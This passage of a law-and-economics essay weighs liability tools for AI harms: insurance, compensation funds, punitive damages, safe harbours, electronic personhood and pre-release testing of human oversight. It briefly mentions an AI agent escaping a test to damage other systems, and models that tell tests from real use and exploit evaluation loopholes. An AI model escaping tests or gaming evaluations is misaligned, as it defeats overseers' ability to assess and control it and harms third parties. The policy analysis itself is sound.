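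They also expect manufacturers to build in ways of recording what operators do, because proving an operator careless would save the manufacturer money. The records could expose hospitals that approve everything, but the manufacturer would also have a strong financial reason to blame the pharmacist. If courts hold her to a standard that few people can meet, most accidents will count as the hospital's fault, and the manufacturer will have little reason to test. The rule therefore depends on courts having a realistic idea of what overseers can do.

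It also requires an operator with some control. Guerra and colleagues exclude fully autonomous robots from their model, so it is less useful for an AI agent that acts for days without supervision.

### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

The European Parliament also wanted every operator of a high-risk system to have liability insurance, as drivers must. Insurance ensures that the patient gets paid. It can also restore the incentive to test, but only if the insurer knows who tests.

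Suppose the company with €500,000 must buy cover for the full €1,000,000. An insurer that can check the company's work might charge €20,000 if the company doesn't test and €10,000 if it does, leaving aside the insurer's own costs. Testing would then save the company €10,000 in premiums and cost €6,000, so the company would test.

If the insurer charges the same premium whether or not a company tests, insurance can reduce testing. A company with €700,000 would have tested without insurance, because testing reduced its expected liability by €7,000. With full cover at a flat price, it has no financial reason to test. Shavell, in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, draws the same distinction and warns that insurance requirements may keep some parties with few assets out of an activity. That would be good if their products were too dangerous, but it would also exclude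 some useful start-ups.

Insurers have little data on AI accidents and no common test of human oversight, so compulsory cover could easily lead to flat premiums at first. The European Parliament worried that uncertainty would make premiums too high and that operators would choose the cheapest policy over the best cover. Requiring companies to share their incident data with insurers would help.

A compensation fund can pay people whom insurance does not cover, for example when the responsible company is bankrupt or cannot be identified. The German parliament wants its government to consider a privately financed fund. The European Parliament opposed using public money to fill gaps in AI insurance.

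The main objection to a fund is that a flat levy gives nobody a reason to be careful. If every application company pays €2,000 a year, a company that tests pays the same levy as one that doesn't, plus the cost of its tests. The fund could charge companies with worse records more and recover money from those at fault. It would then need much of the same evidence as a court, but the patient wouldn't have to wait for that evidence before being paid.

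### Punitive damages for near-catastrophes

Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation. Shavell supports damages that exceed the harm when injurers often escape liability. If each injured patient suffers €1,000,000 of harm and only one in four sues successfully, a company that pays only compensation bears a quarter of the harm it causes. It would have to pay €4,000,000 in each successful case to bear all of it.

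In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professor Weil extends this reasoning to disasters after which nobody could pay compensation, including human extinction. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters, and proposes making companies pay for that risk earlier, when they cause a smaller accident that shows they were taking it.

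For example, suppose the way a company runs its AI agents creates a one-in-a-million chance each year of a catastrophe costing €10 trillion, which is an expected loss of €10 million a year. It also creates a 1% chance each year of a smaller accident costing €5 million. To make the company bear the catastrophic risk as well, a court would have to add €1 billion in punitive damages when the smaller accident happens, because 1% of €1 billion is €10 million.

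Weil combines this with strict liability. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which American law makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. A 2026 talk announced by Harvard College adds insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance is needed because a €1 billion punitive award won't deter a company that has only €50 million.

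A serious difficulty is that the court would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If it chose one in 100 million, the award would fall from €1 billion to €10 million, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100. Companies might also focus on preventing the smaller accidents that lead to lawsuits and do little about the catastrophic risk. A comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* accepts this problem and suggests basing the award on how closely the smaller harm is connected to the larger one. That would help, but the court would then have to estimate the strength of that connection too.

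Punitive damages look most useful when the connection is fairly clear, for example when an agent escapes from a test and damages another company's systems. They offer little protection against a catastrophe that comes without a smaller accident first.

### Safe harbours for certified firms

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a set standard. In 2025 the California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, a bill that would let independent bodies certify AI developers and would give those certified some protection against injury claims.

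If the certificate requires the €6,000 test, the poorer company has a good reason to run it, because it can avoid an expected cost of €10,000. Companies also know what the law requires. But they lose the incentive to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a further check costs €1,000 and would cut the risk from 1% to 0.8%. It would prevent €2,000 of expected harm, but a company with full immunity would gain nothing from it.

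A patient injured by a certified application might also get no compensation. And a company could keep its protection after an update that nobody has assessed, a timing problem found elsewhere in AI law. It would be better to give certified companies a rebuttable presumption that they were careful, and end it when they make a substantial modification.

The closest evidence comes from American aviation, where Congress in 1994 protected makers of small aircraft from most lawsuits over planes more than 18 years old. Bertolini reports that accidents were no more or less frequent 20 years later, and takes this as evidence that safety regulation and reputation matter more than product liability. Bertolini also points to Boeing, which lost market value as soon as investors learned about the second 737 MAX crash, long before any court could have ruled.

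But the aviation case is weak evidence about how manufacturers design new products, because new planes remained subject to lawsuits for 18 years. Helland and Tabarrok, the economists whose study Bertolini cites, found fewer accidents among planes that had become exempt, and concluded that owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. This fits the example of the hospital that stops reviewing doses when the company always pays, although a pilot has a much stronger reason to be careful than a pharmacist.

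Reputation also works less well when nobody knows what caused an injury. A plane crash leads to a public investigation, whereas a patient who bleeds after taking a blood thinner may never find out that an AI system chose the dose.

### Making the AI itself liable

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Critics attacked the idea as if it meant that robots had moral rights. Bertolini considers this a misunderstanding, because the law already treats companies as persons for practical reasons, such as keeping their assets separate from their owners'.

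An AI system has only the assets that somebody gives it, so a company could limit its liability by setting up its system as a legal person with little money. If the application company gave its system €50,000, and the patient could sue only the system, testing would reduce the expected payout by just €500. Lawmakers could require more capital or insurance for each system, but they might as well require the company to carry insurance itself.

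An expert group appointed by the European Commission rejected electronic personhood in 2019. A year later, the European Parliament concluded that personhood wasn't necessary, since harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. Bertolini also prefers strict liability and insurance, at least for present and foreseeable technology. This approach seems clearly right for compensation.

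### Where the model fails

The model depends on the company knowing roughly what could go wrong. If nobody has imagined a danger, the company will treat its probability as zero, and even a very large *L* won't make it test for that danger. Strict liability still gives it some reason to search for unknown problems, because it will have to pay for the harm they cause. Negligence gives it less reason, since courts mostly ask about foreseeable risks. Shavell warns that excusing people for unforeseeable accidents makes them less likely to inform themselves.

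The model also assumes that a court can tell who caused the harm. Patients on blood thinners sometimes bleed even when their dose is correct. Suppose the yearly chance of such a bleed at the hospital is 3%, and the untested application adds 2 percentage points. When a patient bleeds, the chance that the application caused it is 2 in 5, or 40%. A court that requires a probability above 50% will never hold the company liable, so liability gives the company no reason to test.

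Shavell describes an alternative in which the company pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. It would pay €400,000 for each bleed, and with a 5% risk of a bleed, its expected cost would be €20,000. After testing, the application adds only 1 percentage point to the risk, so the company's share falls to a quarter, or €250,000 for each bleed. With the risk now at 4%, its expected cost would be €10,000. The company would have the same incentive to test as if everyone knew which bleeds the application had caused.

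However, proportional liability requires the court to know both probabilities, and the company may have most of the data. Each patient also recovers only part of her loss, even if the application injured her but she can't prove it. The method works best for injuries common enough to produce statistics, so it would be difficult to use for a rare accident involving several AI agents.

Some losses are too large for anyone to pay. If an AI system could cause €50 billion of harm and its developer is worth €5 billion, the developer can pay at most a tenth of the damage. It will spend a euro on safety only if that euro prevents at least ten euros of expected harm. Insurance can raise the amount available for compensation, but no insurer can cover a global catastrophe.

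### Rules before release and tests of overseers

A regulator can require the €6,000 test before release, even from a company with no money. This is the main advantage of pre-release rules over liability. Micallef Grimaud describes the EU's move in this direction, from plans for liability reform to an emphasis on compliance before release.

The disadvantage of required testing is that the regulator must know which test to require. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous model could therefore pass. Liability doesn't depend on predicting the right test, and it still gives companies a reason to fix problems after release.

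Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should play the central role in governing the most advanced AI. Weil was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil's case is strong for harms that are common enough to produce lawsuits and small enough to pay for. For the largest risks, relying on a payment that comes only after an accident seems unwise, so some rules must apply before release, even if they are imperfect.

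While the AI Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine published a recommendation to require randomised controlled trials of human oversight as part of the conformity assessment. If a system showed biases that its overseers couldn't prevent, companies would have to change it before using it. The recommendation cited an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

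A trial of the dosing application might give pharmacists several hundred past cases, including some in which the application's recommendation was wrong. Researchers would randomly assign pharmacists to work with or without the application's advice, then compare both groups with the application alone. This would show whether pharmacists catch the application's errors and whether they add any of their own.

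The result would matter in the earlier example, which assumed that a pharmacist halves the risk. After testing, €10,000 of expected harm remains, so a €3,000 review is worth its cost only if it prevents at least 30% of that harm. The physicians in Biro's experiment adequately corrected between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, which is close to that threshold. If pharmacists did no better, a cap on unusually high doses might prevent more harm for the money.

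Courts could also use the trial's figures to judge whether a hospital was careless when it skipped the review or rushed it.

Mandatory trials would cost money and delay some useful products. The provider might also recruit unusually good reviewers for the trial. Regulators could limit these problems by requiring an independent organisation to run the trial with ordinary staff and a normal workload. They could also reserve full trials for systems that rely on a person to prevent serious harm, and require a smaller trial after a major update.
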